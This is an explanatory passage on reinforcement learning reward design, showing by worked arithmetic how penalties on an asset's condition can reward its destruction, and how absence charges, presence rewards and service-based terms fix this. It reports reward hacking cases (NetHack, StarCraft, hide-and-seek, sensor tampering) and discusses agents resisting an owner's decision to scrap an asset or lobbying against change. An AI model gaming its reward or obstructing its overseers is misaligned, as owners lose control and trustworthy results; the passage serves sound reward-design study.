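# Reward terms that protect an asset can teach agents to destroy it

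## How a penalty on an object's condition can reward its removal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The agent's designers choose the reward, and when they want an object kept safe (a server, a data file, a vase on a table), they often subtract points whenever it is damaged or at risk of damage. Unless they have also provided for the object's disappearance, the subtraction stops once the object is gone, because there is nothing left to damage. Destroying the object can then be the easiest way to keep the score up. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a similar case, in which GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, "fixed" a sorting routine by making it always return an empty list. The routine passed the tests because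 an empty list is never out of order.

### Rewards, policies and discounting

At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. The agent's policy determines which action it takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each one. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

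A task may go on indefinitely, so its total reward may grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A point now counts as 1, a point on the next step as γ, and a point on the step after that as γ². The discounted sum is called the return, and the value of a policy is its average return. If the agent receives 1 on every step, its return S is 1 plus the same stream delayed by one step. This means S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). The stream is worth 2 when γ = 0.5, 20 when γ = 0.95 and 100 when γ = 0.99, so an agent with a discount factor close to 1 is far-sighted.

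The asset is the object the designer wants to protect. A condition penalty is a negative reward computed from the asset's damage, risk or exposure while the asset exists. Removal is any act after which the asset no longer counts in the penalty, and its main kinds are destruction and deletion. The absence score is the protective term's reward on each step when no asset exists. Designers can easily leave it unspecified, and it then tends to default to zero, because a program that adds up the damage to all existing assets gets zero when none exist.

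### A worked example

The agent receives a damage penalty of 1 per step if it leaves the asset unguarded. Guarding the asset reduces the damage penalty to 0.2 per step but adds an effort penalty of 0.3 per step. The agent can also remove the asset for a one-time penalty of 2. Removal takes effect at once, so the absence score, which is zero here, applies from that same step. The discount factor is 0.95.

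| Policy | Cost on every step | Cost paid once | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 1 | none | −20 |
| Guard | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | none | −10 |
| Remove | 0 | 2 | −2 |

An agent that optimises this reward perfectly destroys the asset on the first step, because waiting lowers its score. If it guards the asset for n steps and then removes it, its score is a weighted average of −10 and −2, with weights 1 − γⁿ and γⁿ. For any n above zero, this average is below −2, the score for removing the asset immediately.

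Whether removal wins depends on the discount factor γ and on C, the reward the agent loses by removing the asset. Guarding the asset for ever loses 0.5/(1 − γ), so removal wins whenever C is smaller than that. At γ = 0.95, the break-even value of C is 10. With C fixed at 2, removal wins for any discount factor above 0.75, while a more short-sighted agent guards the asset. At γ = 0.99, removal wins for any C below 50, which is a problem because designers usually want an agent that plans ahead. In general, removal wins when C < (a − g)/(1 − γ), where *g* is the best reward per step that the agent can get while the asset exists and *a* is the absence score. In the example, *g* is −0.5 and *a* is 0.

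A designer can do this arithmetic before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend routinely computing the returns of two courses of events that people would readily rank, and checking that the returns rank them in the same order. They applied this check to nine published rewards for self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that stays parked.

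They next look for the indifference point, the probability of success at which a gamble scores the same on average as a safe option. In the example, the safe option is guarding, which scores −10, and the gamble is an attempt at removal that can fail. A successful attempt scores −2. A failed one scores −12.5, made up of −2 for the attempt, −1 for leaving the asset unguarded for one step, and −9.5 for guarding it from the next step on. The indifference point is a success rate of about 24 per cent, so under this reward it is worth trying to destroy the asset even if three attempts in four fail.

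### Why a heavier penalty can backfire

A designer who sees an agent neglect or destroy an asset may well increase the weight on damage, but this can cause an agent that would have guarded the asset to destroy it. Suppose the penalty for removal is 12 instead of 2. The total penalty for guarding is 10, so the agent guards. Doubling the weight on damage brings the penalty for guarding to 0.3 for effort plus 0.4 for damage on each step, or 14 in total. The penalty for removal is still 12, so the agent now destroys the asset.

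With a weight *w* on damage, the agent loses 20*w* in reward by neglecting the asset, 6 + 4*w* by guarding it, and 12 by removing it. Guarding loses the least only when *w* is between 0.375 and 1.5. Below that range the agent neglects the asset, and above it the agent removes it. Reducing the loss from removal lowers the top of the range, and once that loss is 7.5 or less, no weight makes guarding the best policy. In the original example the loss from removal is only 2, so the agent neglects the asset at weights under 0.1 and removes it at weights over 0.1.

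A change in the world can do the same harm as a change in the weight. Suppose the weight stays at 1 and the removal cost at 12, but the threat grows until a guarded asset suffers 0.4 per step instead of 0.2. Guarding again costs 14, which is more than the removal cost, so the agent gives up the asset because the threat to it has grown.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) also limits the size of a protective penalty, but for a different reason. Its agent builds cars and has an incentive to attack a protected core, so the paper proposes a penalty for breaches just large enough to cancel whatever the agent could gain from one. An arbitrarily large penalty would lead a capable agent to stop making cars and devote all its resources to defending the core against natural disasters and human attackers. Making the penalty as large as possible is a mistake in both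 cases, even though this agent protects too much and the agent in the example ends up protecting nothing.

### What the failure requires

The penalty can reward removal only if the agent is able to remove the asset. If no action can take the asset out of the penalty, the agent can only choose between −10 and −20, and the penalty works as intended. But designers can be wrong about what is possible. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. Although nobody had written an action for deleting a ramp, the hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle, so that a flaw in the simulated physics forced the ramps through the wall and out of the game.

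Absence also has to score better than the *best attainable* presence, not just better than a typical or neglected asset. If guarding took no effort and prevented all damage, keeping the asset would lose no reward, and any removal that lost some would score worse. Imperfect guarding would still beat a removal that loses 2 if effort and remaining damage together took away less than 0.1 per step. Similarly, removal loses if the asset contributes enough to the agent's main task. If it adds 0.6 per step to the main-task reward, guarding yields a small net gain that removal would forfeit. The designer can also lower the absence score, for instance by penalizing every step on which the asset is missing.

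The immediate loss of reward from removal must also be small enough, counting effort, one-off fines and anything else that reduces the agent's reward at the time. If this loss is too large, the agent guards the asset, but the margin may be thin. With a loss of 12, the asset is safe at γ = 0.95. If an engineer raises γ to 0.96, perhaps to improve planning in an unrelated part of the task, the break-even loss rises to 12.5 and the agent removes the asset.

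Finally, all the figures so far describe the best policy, and a learning algorithm may not find it. Removing the object lowers the reward by 2 on that step, while guarding it lowers the reward by 0.5 on each step, so removal gives a higher total only from the fifth step. An agent that rarely tries removal, or that considers only the next few rewards, may go on guarding.

If a weak agent leaves the asset alone, that is poor evidence that the reward is sound. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm can find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the objective, while a poorer algorithm finds none and so behaves more as its designers intended. Dharna and colleagues describe a case that supports this. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels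 down. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of games, an unprecedented rate, without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, then waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms trained in the same environment had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored better.

### Specification gaming and its neighbours

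An agent that removes an object to avoid a penalty on its condition is engaging in specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, but it flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

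Dharna and colleagues sort such cases into two overlapping groups, those in which the reward is flawed and those in which the environment permits something it should not. Removal belongs mainly in the first group, though a designer can address it either by rewriting the reward or by taking away the action that removes the asset. Their collection also contains essentially the same mechanism with the sign reversed. Researchers rewarded agents in the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regenerate. The agents learned to spare those units, wait for the shields to recover and strike again. Killing a unit would have ended the reward for damaging it, just as destroying an asset ends the penalty on its condition.

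Several other failures look similar from outside and call for different repairs.

An agent can also avoid the penalty by tampering with the sensor. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and closes its eyes. Suppose the agent in the example could cover the damage sensor by giving up 2 points of reward. Its recorded score would be −2, the same as for removal. If someone recomputed the penalty from the true state of the world, the agent that covered the sensor would drop to −22 because it neglected a real asset, while the agent that removed the asset would still score −2 because there is no damage. An accurate, tamper-proof sensor therefore prevents tampering but does not reduce the incentive for removal. Papers classify tampering differently. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via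 Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists specification gaming and reward tampering as separate categories, while Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the line between tampering and other gaming somewhat imprecise.

Accidental side effects are another related problem. In the standard example, again from Amodei and colleagues, a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path. The reward has no term for the vase, and a penalty for breaking it would help. In the worked example, the penalty is the agent's only reason to remove the asset. With the weight on damage set to zero, the agent loses nothing by neglecting the asset, 6 by guarding it and 2 by removing it, so it leaves the asset alone. Amodei and colleagues noticed the danger in passing, remarking that an agent penalised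 for its power to affect things may destroy a vase to rid itself of the option of breaking it later. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes a similar preference in which agents under a simple penalty for changing their surroundings would rather destroy pattern-making objects than let them make new patterns.

The third related problem is avoidance. Knox and colleagues discuss the worry that a heavy penalty for collisions will teach a car never to move. *RLVP* (2026) calls the general problem the inaction trap. In its experiments, agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, had zero task success on every random seed, but they destroyed nothing. Avoidance works when the penalty arises only from the agent's own conduct, because an agent that does nothing then incurs no penalty. A penalty on an object's condition keeps accruing even when the agent does nothing. An agent that stays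 away from the asset is therefore neglecting it, which is the worst policy in the table.

### How rare safe proxies are

Judging whether a policy games a reward requires a second standard. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) give each test environment a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaves as intended. Skalse and colleagues use two reward functions, a true reward that captures what the designer wants and a proxy that the agent optimises. For a given environment and set of policies, they call the pair hackable if the set contains two policies that the two rewards rank in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

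In the worked example, suppose the designer considers a missing asset as bad as a fully damaged one, with a penalty of 1 per step. Removal then has a true value of −2 − 20 = −22. The table adds another proxy, which subtracts 0.9 for each step the asset is missing, slightly less than the designer's penalty of 1.

| Policy | True reward | Condition penalty | Penalty plus 0.9 for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
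| Guard | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neglect | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Remove | −22 | −2 | −20 |

The plain condition penalty is hackable because it ranks removal above guarding, which reverses their order under the true reward. It even ranks the worst policy first.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. Over this set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The、theorem also holds when the set is limited to policies that score close to the best.

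The proxy in the last column shows why the condition is so hard to meet. It ties neglect with removal but never reverses the true order of the three policies in the table. A fourth policy could choose at random at the start, guarding the asset for ever with probability 0.1 and removing it with probability 0.9. The proxy gives this policy −19, which is better than neglect, but its true value is −20.8, which is worse. Mixing policies exposes any difference in how the two rewards space the options, even when their orderings of the unmixed options are compatible.

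The result is more favourable for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all policies that never randomise in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which derives the main theorem by a different route, found that the finite-set result needs an extra condition. The policies' discounted visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state and give later visits less weight, must not all lie on a single line. This exception is a degenerate case and does not change the broader conclusion.

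The main theorem alone should not worry a designer much. The proxy with the 0.9 charge is hackable, but its best policy is guarding, which the designer also prefers. The proxy reverses the ranking of two bad policies, neither of which a well-trained agent would adopt. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and add that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition that separates the two proxies better. It starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving, under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. Suppose the base policy sometimes guards the asset, sometimes neglects it and never removes it. Its true value lies between −20 and −10. Maximising the proxy with the absence charge leads to guarding,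 which has a true value of −10, so that proxy is not hackable. Maximising the plain condition penalty leads to removal, which has a true value of −22, so that proxy is hackable. This happens even though the condition penalty correlates perfectly with the true reward under the base policy. The two are equal on every step that policy ever takes, so no amount of data from it would show a difference between them.

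## What score to give an object that no longer exists

In the worked example, the condition penalty and the designer's true reward differ only in the score they give to steps where the asset no longer exists. A deleted file is neither intact nor corrupted, so its condition is undefined, but a reward function still has to return a number on every step. The usual default is zero, which on a damage scale also means the object is undamaged. The condition penalty therefore gives the agent the same score for deleting the file as for keeping it in perfect condition.

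### Averages over survivors and fixed lists

When there are several assets, the designer also has to decide which ones to count. Suppose an agent looks after ten servers whose damage scores are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The table shows the penalty per step under three ways of combining the scores.

| Penalty | All ten kept | Worst one deleted | Only the best one left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
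| Average damage of existing servers | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | undefined |
| Total damage of existing servers | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total over a fixed list, with 1.2 for each missing server | 5.5 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 12 |

Deleting a server with above-average damage lowers the average, so the agent can keep deleting until only the least damaged one remains. It can also lower the average without deleting anything. Adding ten undamaged dummy servers, for example, reduces it from 0.55 to 0.275. Dummies don't change the total damage across existing servers, but deleting any damaged server lowers it.

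For the fixed list, the designer writes down ten server names at the start and scores each one on every step, whether or not the server still exists. If a missing server scores zero, the list does not help, because the total is the same as the total over existing servers. If it scores 1, deleting the worst server leaves the total at 5.5, and any saving in effort makes the deletion worthwhile. A score of 1.2 makes every deletion a loss. If genuine new servers arrive later, the designer has to add them to the list, but must never remove a server because it has disappeared.

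### Truncation by death

Medical statisticians have the same problem, which they call truncation by death, when some patients in a trial die before their quality of life is measured. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, argues that a dead patient's quality of life is undefined rather than missing, so methods for filling in missing data do not apply.

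Rubin's invented example shows how comparing only survivors can mislead. With the treatment, 60 per cent of patients survive and their quality of life averages 700. Without it, only 40 per cent survive, but they average 750. Comparing survivors favours withholding the treatment, even though more patients die without it. Two fifths of all patients survive only if treated, and their quality of life is low, at 600. Without treatment they drop out of the average, just as the worst servers do when the agent deletes them. Among patients who would survive either way, the treatment raises quality of life from 700 to 900.

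*Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* (Herbert, Kasza and Bø, 2018) explains that random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but selecting patients for analysis by something that happened afterwards can destroy that comparability. The practice is still common. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* (Pham, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of trials in leading medical journals, which found that the handling of death was unclear more often than that of any other event of its kind. In many of these trials, the analysts had left out the patients who died.

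Pham and colleagues explain four strategies from an international guideline on clinical trials, using a radiotherapy trial in which nearly two fifths of the 686 patients had died by the eighth week. One of these, the hypothetical strategy, is to estimate what a patient's quality of life would have been if the patient had not died. They doubt that such an estimate has a clear meaning in cancer trials, since nobody can say how the patients would have avoided dying. A designer with a good simulator is better placed, because they can simulate what would have happened if the agent had left the asset alone.

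The while-alive strategy uses only values from before the death, such as the last one. For a reward, this would mean freezing the asset's damage score at its last value. That does not work, because the agent in the example could guard the asset for one step, bringing its damage down to 0.2, and remove it on the next. After that, it would lose 0.2 per step for damage and nothing for effort. Its total score would be −6.2, still better than the −10 for guarding.

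The principal stratum strategy compares treatments only among patients who would survive whichever one they received. The average effect of treatment on these always-survivors is called the survivor average causal effect, and it is 200 in Rubin's example. The comparison is fair because it covers the same people under both treatments. In medicine, always-survivors are hard to identify. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) points out that each patient gets only one treatment, so nobody observes whether that patient would also have survived the other.

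A simulator could remove this difficulty too, but the survivor average causal effect would still fail as a reward because it averages only over always-survivors, the assets that would still exist whatever the agent did. If the agent can delete each of the ten servers, there are no always-survivors and the score is undefined. If it can delete only nine, the score depends on the tenth alone, and nothing the agent does to the other nine affects it.

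Statisticians have faced a version of this problem when searching for good treatment policies. Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, score multistage treatment plans by the outcomes of always-survivors. Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, warn that a policy can do well on such a score while causing deaths among other patients. They therefore require a new policy's survival rate to be at least as high as a benchmark policy's. They also assume that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. That is reasonable for a treatment meant to save lives, but a designer cannot assume it of an agent that can delete things.

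### Giving death a number

The remaining strategy, the composite outcome, carries over to reward design. It scores death on the same scale used for living patients. Pham and colleagues use 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean better health, and mention a negative value as an alternative. Zero works there only because it is the bad end of the scale. *Clinical effectiveness of a modified muscle sparing posterior technique*, a report on a hip surgery trial, includes a composite analysis of pain scores that gives patients who died a 10, the worst possible score; a 0 would have counted them as free of pain.

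Some trials place death below every living state. *Prevention of Decline in Cognition after Stroke Trial (PODCAST)* gives two reasons: death should not tie with the worst outcome among the living, and leaving out the dead would be worse still. Worst-rank methods rank all patients, with the dead at the bottom. In a reanalysis of two dialysis trials, *Methods for Addressing Missing Patient-Reported Outcome Data in Longitudinal Clinical Trials* ranks earlier deaths below later ones. An absence charge, a penalty on each step the asset is missing, has the same effect, since an agent that removes the asset earlier is penalized for more steps. But a reward needs more than a ranking. An agent weighs amounts of reward against each other, so the designer also has to choose how much worse absence is.

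A familiar scale can score death above some living states. In *PRECIOUS*, de Jonge, Woodhouse and colleagues (2020) set out to give patients who die a value one unit worse than any living value. On a memory and reasoning test that runs from 0 to 30, death scores −1, as intended. But for EQ-5D-5L, a common quality-of-life questionnaire, their plan lists living values from −0.5 to 1 and gives death a 0, which is above the worst living states. The zero comes from the scale itself. *Impact of long COVID on health-related quality-of-life* explains that British values for the questionnaire come from population studies of how people value different states of health, with death fixed at zero and states considered worse than death going down to −0.594. This scale may represent people's preferences well, but it would be a dangerous reward for an agent that must never let a patient die, because death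 would raise the score of any patient below zero.

Rubin objects to giving death a number because the number is a value judgement. An elderly patient may prefer a poor quality of life to death, while an athlete may not. Rubin also shows that the number can hide a treatment's benefit. If the four types of patient in the example were equally common and undefined values counted as zero, the average effect of treatment on quality of life would be zero, even though the treatment helps everyone for whom the effect is defined. *Functional Loss and Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* similarly notes that composite outcomes mix improvements in physical function with improvements in survival.

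These are good objections to a composite used as a measurement, but they are much weaker against one used as a reward. A reward is already a value judgement, and the designer wants it to cover both the asset's condition and its existence. If the designer doesn't choose a score for an asset that no longer exists, it gets the default score, which is usually zero.

### Pricing absence in the example

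In the example, removing the object lowers the agent's total reward by 2, and guarding it lowers the reward by 0.5 per step, or 10 over 20 steps. If the designer adds a penalty of *c* for each step the object is absent, removal lowers the total by 2 + 20*c*. Guarding is better when 2 + 20*c* is more than 10, so *c* must exceed 0.4. This threshold is below the 0.5 per step lost by guarding because the one-time loss of 2 from removal averages 0.1 per step over the 20 steps.

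Now suppose attacks become so severe that even the best attainable care loses 3 per step, and neglect loses more. Keeping the asset then loses 60 in total, so the charge must exceed 2.9 to deter removal. A designer might have set the charge at 1, reasoning that a missing asset is as bad as one fully damaged under the old threat. Removal then loses only 22, so the agent removes the asset.

By the condition in the previous section, removal wins when *C* < (*a* − *g*)/(1 − γ). An absence charge of *c* sets the absence score *a* to −*c*, so in general the asset is safe when *c* > −*g* − (1 − γ)*C*, where −*g* is the loss per step under the best attainable care and *C* is the one-off loss from removal.

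A designer seldom knows in advance how bad things will get or for how long. If the severe attacks last only ten steps and guarding then goes back to reducing the reward by 0.5 per step, the agent loses about 30 in total by keeping the asset, and a penalty just above 1.4 for each step without it is enough. To cover every case, the designer can set the penalty higher than the loss on the worst step the asset could ever bring. That loss must include the effort of guarding and any main-task reward the agent would gain by being rid of the asset. Every step without the asset then scores lower than any step with it, so the agent cannot gain by removing it, however long the bad period lasts.

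A penalty for each step the asset is absent has a practical advantage over a larger one-time penalty for removing it. The one-time penalty needed to protect the asset rises with the discount factor, while an absence penalty of 0.5 per step is enough at any discount factor. This is because the agent loses 0.5 per step whether it guards the asset or removes it, and if it removes the asset it loses another 2.

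The absence charge also fixes the problem with heavier damage penalties, provided that it grows with them. If the designer sets both the damage weight and the absence charge to *w*, the total penalty is 20*w* for neglect, 6 + 4*w* for guarding, and 2 + 20*w* for removal. Guarding has the lowest penalty whenever *w* is above 0.375. Without the charge, no damage weight made guarding the best policy in the original example.

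### Published bounds on the penalty

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar rule for keeping an agent out of unsafe states, such as a robot's falling over. In their model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there for ever and loses *c* on every step. Other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After an unsafe action, up to *H* steps may pass before the violation, and the agent can collect at most r_max on each of them. An agent that acts safely gets at least r_min on every step. Comparing the two totals shows that safe actions are always better when

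c > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

If the asset's absence counts as the unsafe state and removal takes effect at once, *H* is zero and the formula reduces to *c* > −r_min, which means that absence must score lower than the worst state in which the asset still exists. A delay raises the minimum penalty, because the agent benefits from its act before the penalty begins. If rewards with the asset range from −1 to 0 and γ is 0.95, the penalty must exceed 1 when removal is immediate, 1.67 when the asset disappears ten steps after the act that causes its removal, and 169 when it disappears after a hundred steps. An agent that lets the lease on a rented server lapse, instead of deleting the server, is taking advantage of such a delay.

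These numbers are usually higher than necessary, because the bound compares the worst safe course with the best unsafe one. The proof also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that an agent in a safe state can always stay safe. The program that Thomas and colleagues built estimates r_min and r_max from the rewards observed so far and updates the penalty during training. This would account for a threat that grew worse, but only after the agent had encountered it.

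Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study a penalty that the agent receives once, in tasks without discounting that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. Their bound on the penalty multiplies the range of ordinary rewards by the longest average time that a policy takes to finish, then divides by controllability, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending. With a reward range of 1, a longest average time of 20 steps and a controllability of 1, the bound is 20. With a controllability of 0.1, it is 200. Like the one-off fine in the example, this penalty has to grow with the length of the task. They also found that larger penalties slowed learning in a small grid world with a lava square to avoid.

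All these bounds need a limit on what the agent can gain. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* penalizes attacks on the car-making agent's core. An agent that broke in could feed in false production figures and increase its reward enormously, so the paper caps the production reward at twice the rate that the designers expect over the next few months and sets the penalty based on that cap.

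According to *Safe Value Functions* (2021), any penalty above a certain size makes the best policies safe. This is compatible with the previous section's warning that a huge penalty would lead an agent to put everything into defence. If the agent can avoid the penalty with certainty, a larger one changes nothing. But when accidents can destroy the asset despite good care, increasing the penalty makes it worthwhile to devote more resources to precautions.

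Suppose the guarded asset in the example has a 1 per cent chance of being lost on each step, and the agent could prevent such accidents by spending a further 2 per step on fortifications. This over-preservation begins when the absence charge exceeds about 13, because the fortifications then become worthwhile. Removal is already a bad idea at any charge above about 0.4, so the designer has plenty of room between the two. The natural choice within that range is the owner's actual loss from going without the asset. If that loss is smaller than the cost of guarding, the owner may be better off without the asset, and removing it is no failure.

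### Rewarding presence instead

A designer can also give the agent a presence reward, which is a positive reward for every step the asset exists. In the example, an absence charge of 0.5 gives −10 for guarding, −20 for neglect and −12 for removal. A presence reward of 0.5 gives 0, −10 and −2. Every score rises by 10, or 0.5 per step over the whole task, so the order of the policies and the gaps between them stay the same. Like the absence charge, the presence reward must exceed 0.4.

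Presence rewards are already common in simulated robotics. Several standard tasks in which a robot learns to walk include an "alive bonus", a constant reward for each time step before the robot falls. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from three tasks because it encoded part of the safety goal they wanted to test.

A presence reward and an absence penalty are equivalent only if the task lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does. A task that ends when the asset is destroyed needs separate treatment. The reward and the penalty must also cover the same list of assets. If the reward covers any server that exists, the agent can increase its score by creating servers that nobody needs, whereas a penalty covering only ten named servers gives it no reason to do so.

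### An asset the owner wants to scrap

Penalizing the agent for each step the asset is absent can give it an incentive to stop the owner from scrapping the asset. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step and the owner decides to scrap the asset with 20 steps left. The agent will lose 20 instead of the 10 it would have lost by guarding the asset, so it gains from stopping the owner in any way that reduces its reward by less than a further 10.

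The designer could waive the charge when the owner approves the removal. The agent then benefits from approval, since it takes no further losses after an approved removal. It could neglect the asset until the owner gives up on it, which scores better than guarding it if the owner gives up within 13 steps.

A better fix is to make the agent's score independent of the decision. If the agent keeps losing 0.5 per step after an approved removal, as it would have while guarding the object, it scores −10 either way and has no reason to prevent or cause the removal. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* uses a similar compensating term for a related problem. In a simulation, people eventually tell a car-making agent to switch from petrol to electric cars, and the agent can divert resources to lobbying against the change. Without the compensating term, the agent lobbied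 whenever lobbying had any effect, but it never lobbied with the term in place.

### Copies, vaults and the service an asset gives

Suppose the asset is a customer database, and the reward function checks that a database of the right name exists and contains no errors. The agent could delete the original, losing 2 points, and put an empty database in its place, losing 1 more. The empty database passes the check and needs no guarding, so the agent's score is −3. Comparing the contents with a stored copy would detect the swap, but it would also count every legitimate new entry as damage. An agent could also fool cameras and other sensors. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* notes that its factory agent might stage fake scenes in front of the sensor that counts finished cars.

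The agent could also keep the real database but encrypt the data and disconnect the machine, for a one-off penalty of 4. The database would still exist and the agent would score −4, but nobody could damage the database or use it, including its owner.

In both cases the object passes every test of existence and condition, but the owner has lost what the object was for. This suggests rewarding the agent for the service the asset provides, such as the customer queries the database answers correctly. Suppose full service is worth 1 per step and damage reduces it in proportion, so a guarded database provides 0.8. The last column of the table gives the agent's penalty for the service the owner goes without.

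| Policy | Absence charge of 1 | Charge for lost service |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | −10 | −10 |
| Neglect | −20 | −20 |
| Remove | −22 | −22 |
| Replace with an empty copy | −3 | −23 |
| Lock away | −4 | −24 |

The scores for the first three policies are identical. A missing database answers no queries, so the penalty for absence follows from the definition of the service and the designer need not think of it separately. The empty copy and the locked machine answer no queries either, so the agent no longer gains from them. Some network defence simulators include rewards of this type.

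Service is a poor measure of the value of things that are rarely needed. A backup may do nothing for years and then save a company. If the backup is needed only once, a hundred steps from now, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the value of that service to 0.6 per cent of what it would be today, so the agent would delete the backup for almost any saving. The designer could count readiness as a service and test it with regular drills. Service also leaves out any value an original has for its own sake. A good reproduction of a painting may draw as many visitors as the original, so a reward based on visitor numbers would let the agent throw the original away.

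An agent with a short horizon may also overuse an asset until it breaks, because heavy use earns reward now and the breakdown comes later. Park and colleagues describe the opposite danger in medicine, where treatment plans that maximise survival alone may neglect patients' well-being. A designer who cares about both the service an asset provides and its long-term condition probably has to score both.

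Finally, service depends on demand, which the agent may be able to influence. If it earns a reward for every query answered, it can send queries to itself. If it is penalized for every query that goes unanswered, it can make the database so slow or difficult to reach that customers stop sending queries. The penalty then stops because there is nothing left to count, as happened when the agent destroyed the asset.

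## Episodes that end with the object, and reward shaping

In the worked example, the task continues after removal, so the agent keeps receiving a penalty for the asset's absence. Many training programs instead end the episode when the asset is gone, since there is nothing left to practise on. The agent receives no reward after an episode ends, which has the same effect on its total reward as receiving zero on every later step. Ending the episode therefore sets the absence score to zero, whatever number the designer chose for it.

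Suppose removing the object ends the episode in the example. Guarding still scores −10 and removal −2. In a continuing task, a penalty of 1 for each step the object is absent would lower removal's score to −22. Here there are no later steps, so the program can apply the penalty at most once, on the final step, which lowers removal's score to −3.

Rewards and penalties given before the episode ends still work. A one-off penalty for removal must exceed 8 to make removal lose more than the 10 lost by guarding. A presence reward must exceed 0.4 per step, as in the continuing task, because an agent that removes the asset forfeits all later presence rewards. A one-off penalty of 8 equals the discounted total of a 0.4 penalty on every step from removal onwards, so a designer can convert any per-step absence penalty into a final one by dividing it by 1 − γ. As in a continuing task, the penalty must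 grow with the discount factor, and at γ = 0.99 it must exceed 48.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, but it can reverse the best policy if removing the object ends the episode. The table shows the example with 1 added to every reward.

| Policy | Original rewards | Plus 1, task never ends | Plus 1, removal ends the episode |
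|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Neglect | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove | −2 | 18 | −1 |

Every policy gains 20 in the middle column, so their order stays the same. In the last column, an agent that removes the asset collects the extra point once, while the other two collect it for ever. Guarding becomes the best policy when the constant is above about 0.42. Conversely, subtracting a constant from positive rewards can turn a safe reward into one that favours removal.

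Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, showed how much this can harm performance. The task was to balance a simulated double pendulum, and an episode ended if the agent failed. The original rewards were positive. Kobayashi subtracted 10, the largest reward available on a step, from each one and trained agents that, as is usual, gave the state after the end a value of zero. The agents learned to fail repeatedly, and their average score, measured with the original rewards, fell from 5,500.9 to 35.6 under one learning algorithm and from 8,662.3 to 35.5 under another.

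Kobayashi also trained a real robot, a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar, to swing with all its joints moving in the same direction. The reward was negative on every step, and the program ended an attempt when the current in any motor exceeded 1 ampere. The agents that valued the end at zero learned to trip this limit as fast as they could. Current limits normally protect motors, but here overloading a motor stopped the loss of points. The reward contained no term for the motors' condition, so the case shows the effect of the ending alone. Each method had only three runs.

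The remedy in both experiments was to assign a deliberately low value to the state after an episode ended. This change let the pendulum agents recover to 6,019.9 and 8,132.1 despite the negative rewards. But it also made agents undervalue successful endings. On a task where the agent had to reach a target, one of the two algorithms learned more slowly because the agent kept exploring after it had succeeded.

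### The agent's own end and the asset's end

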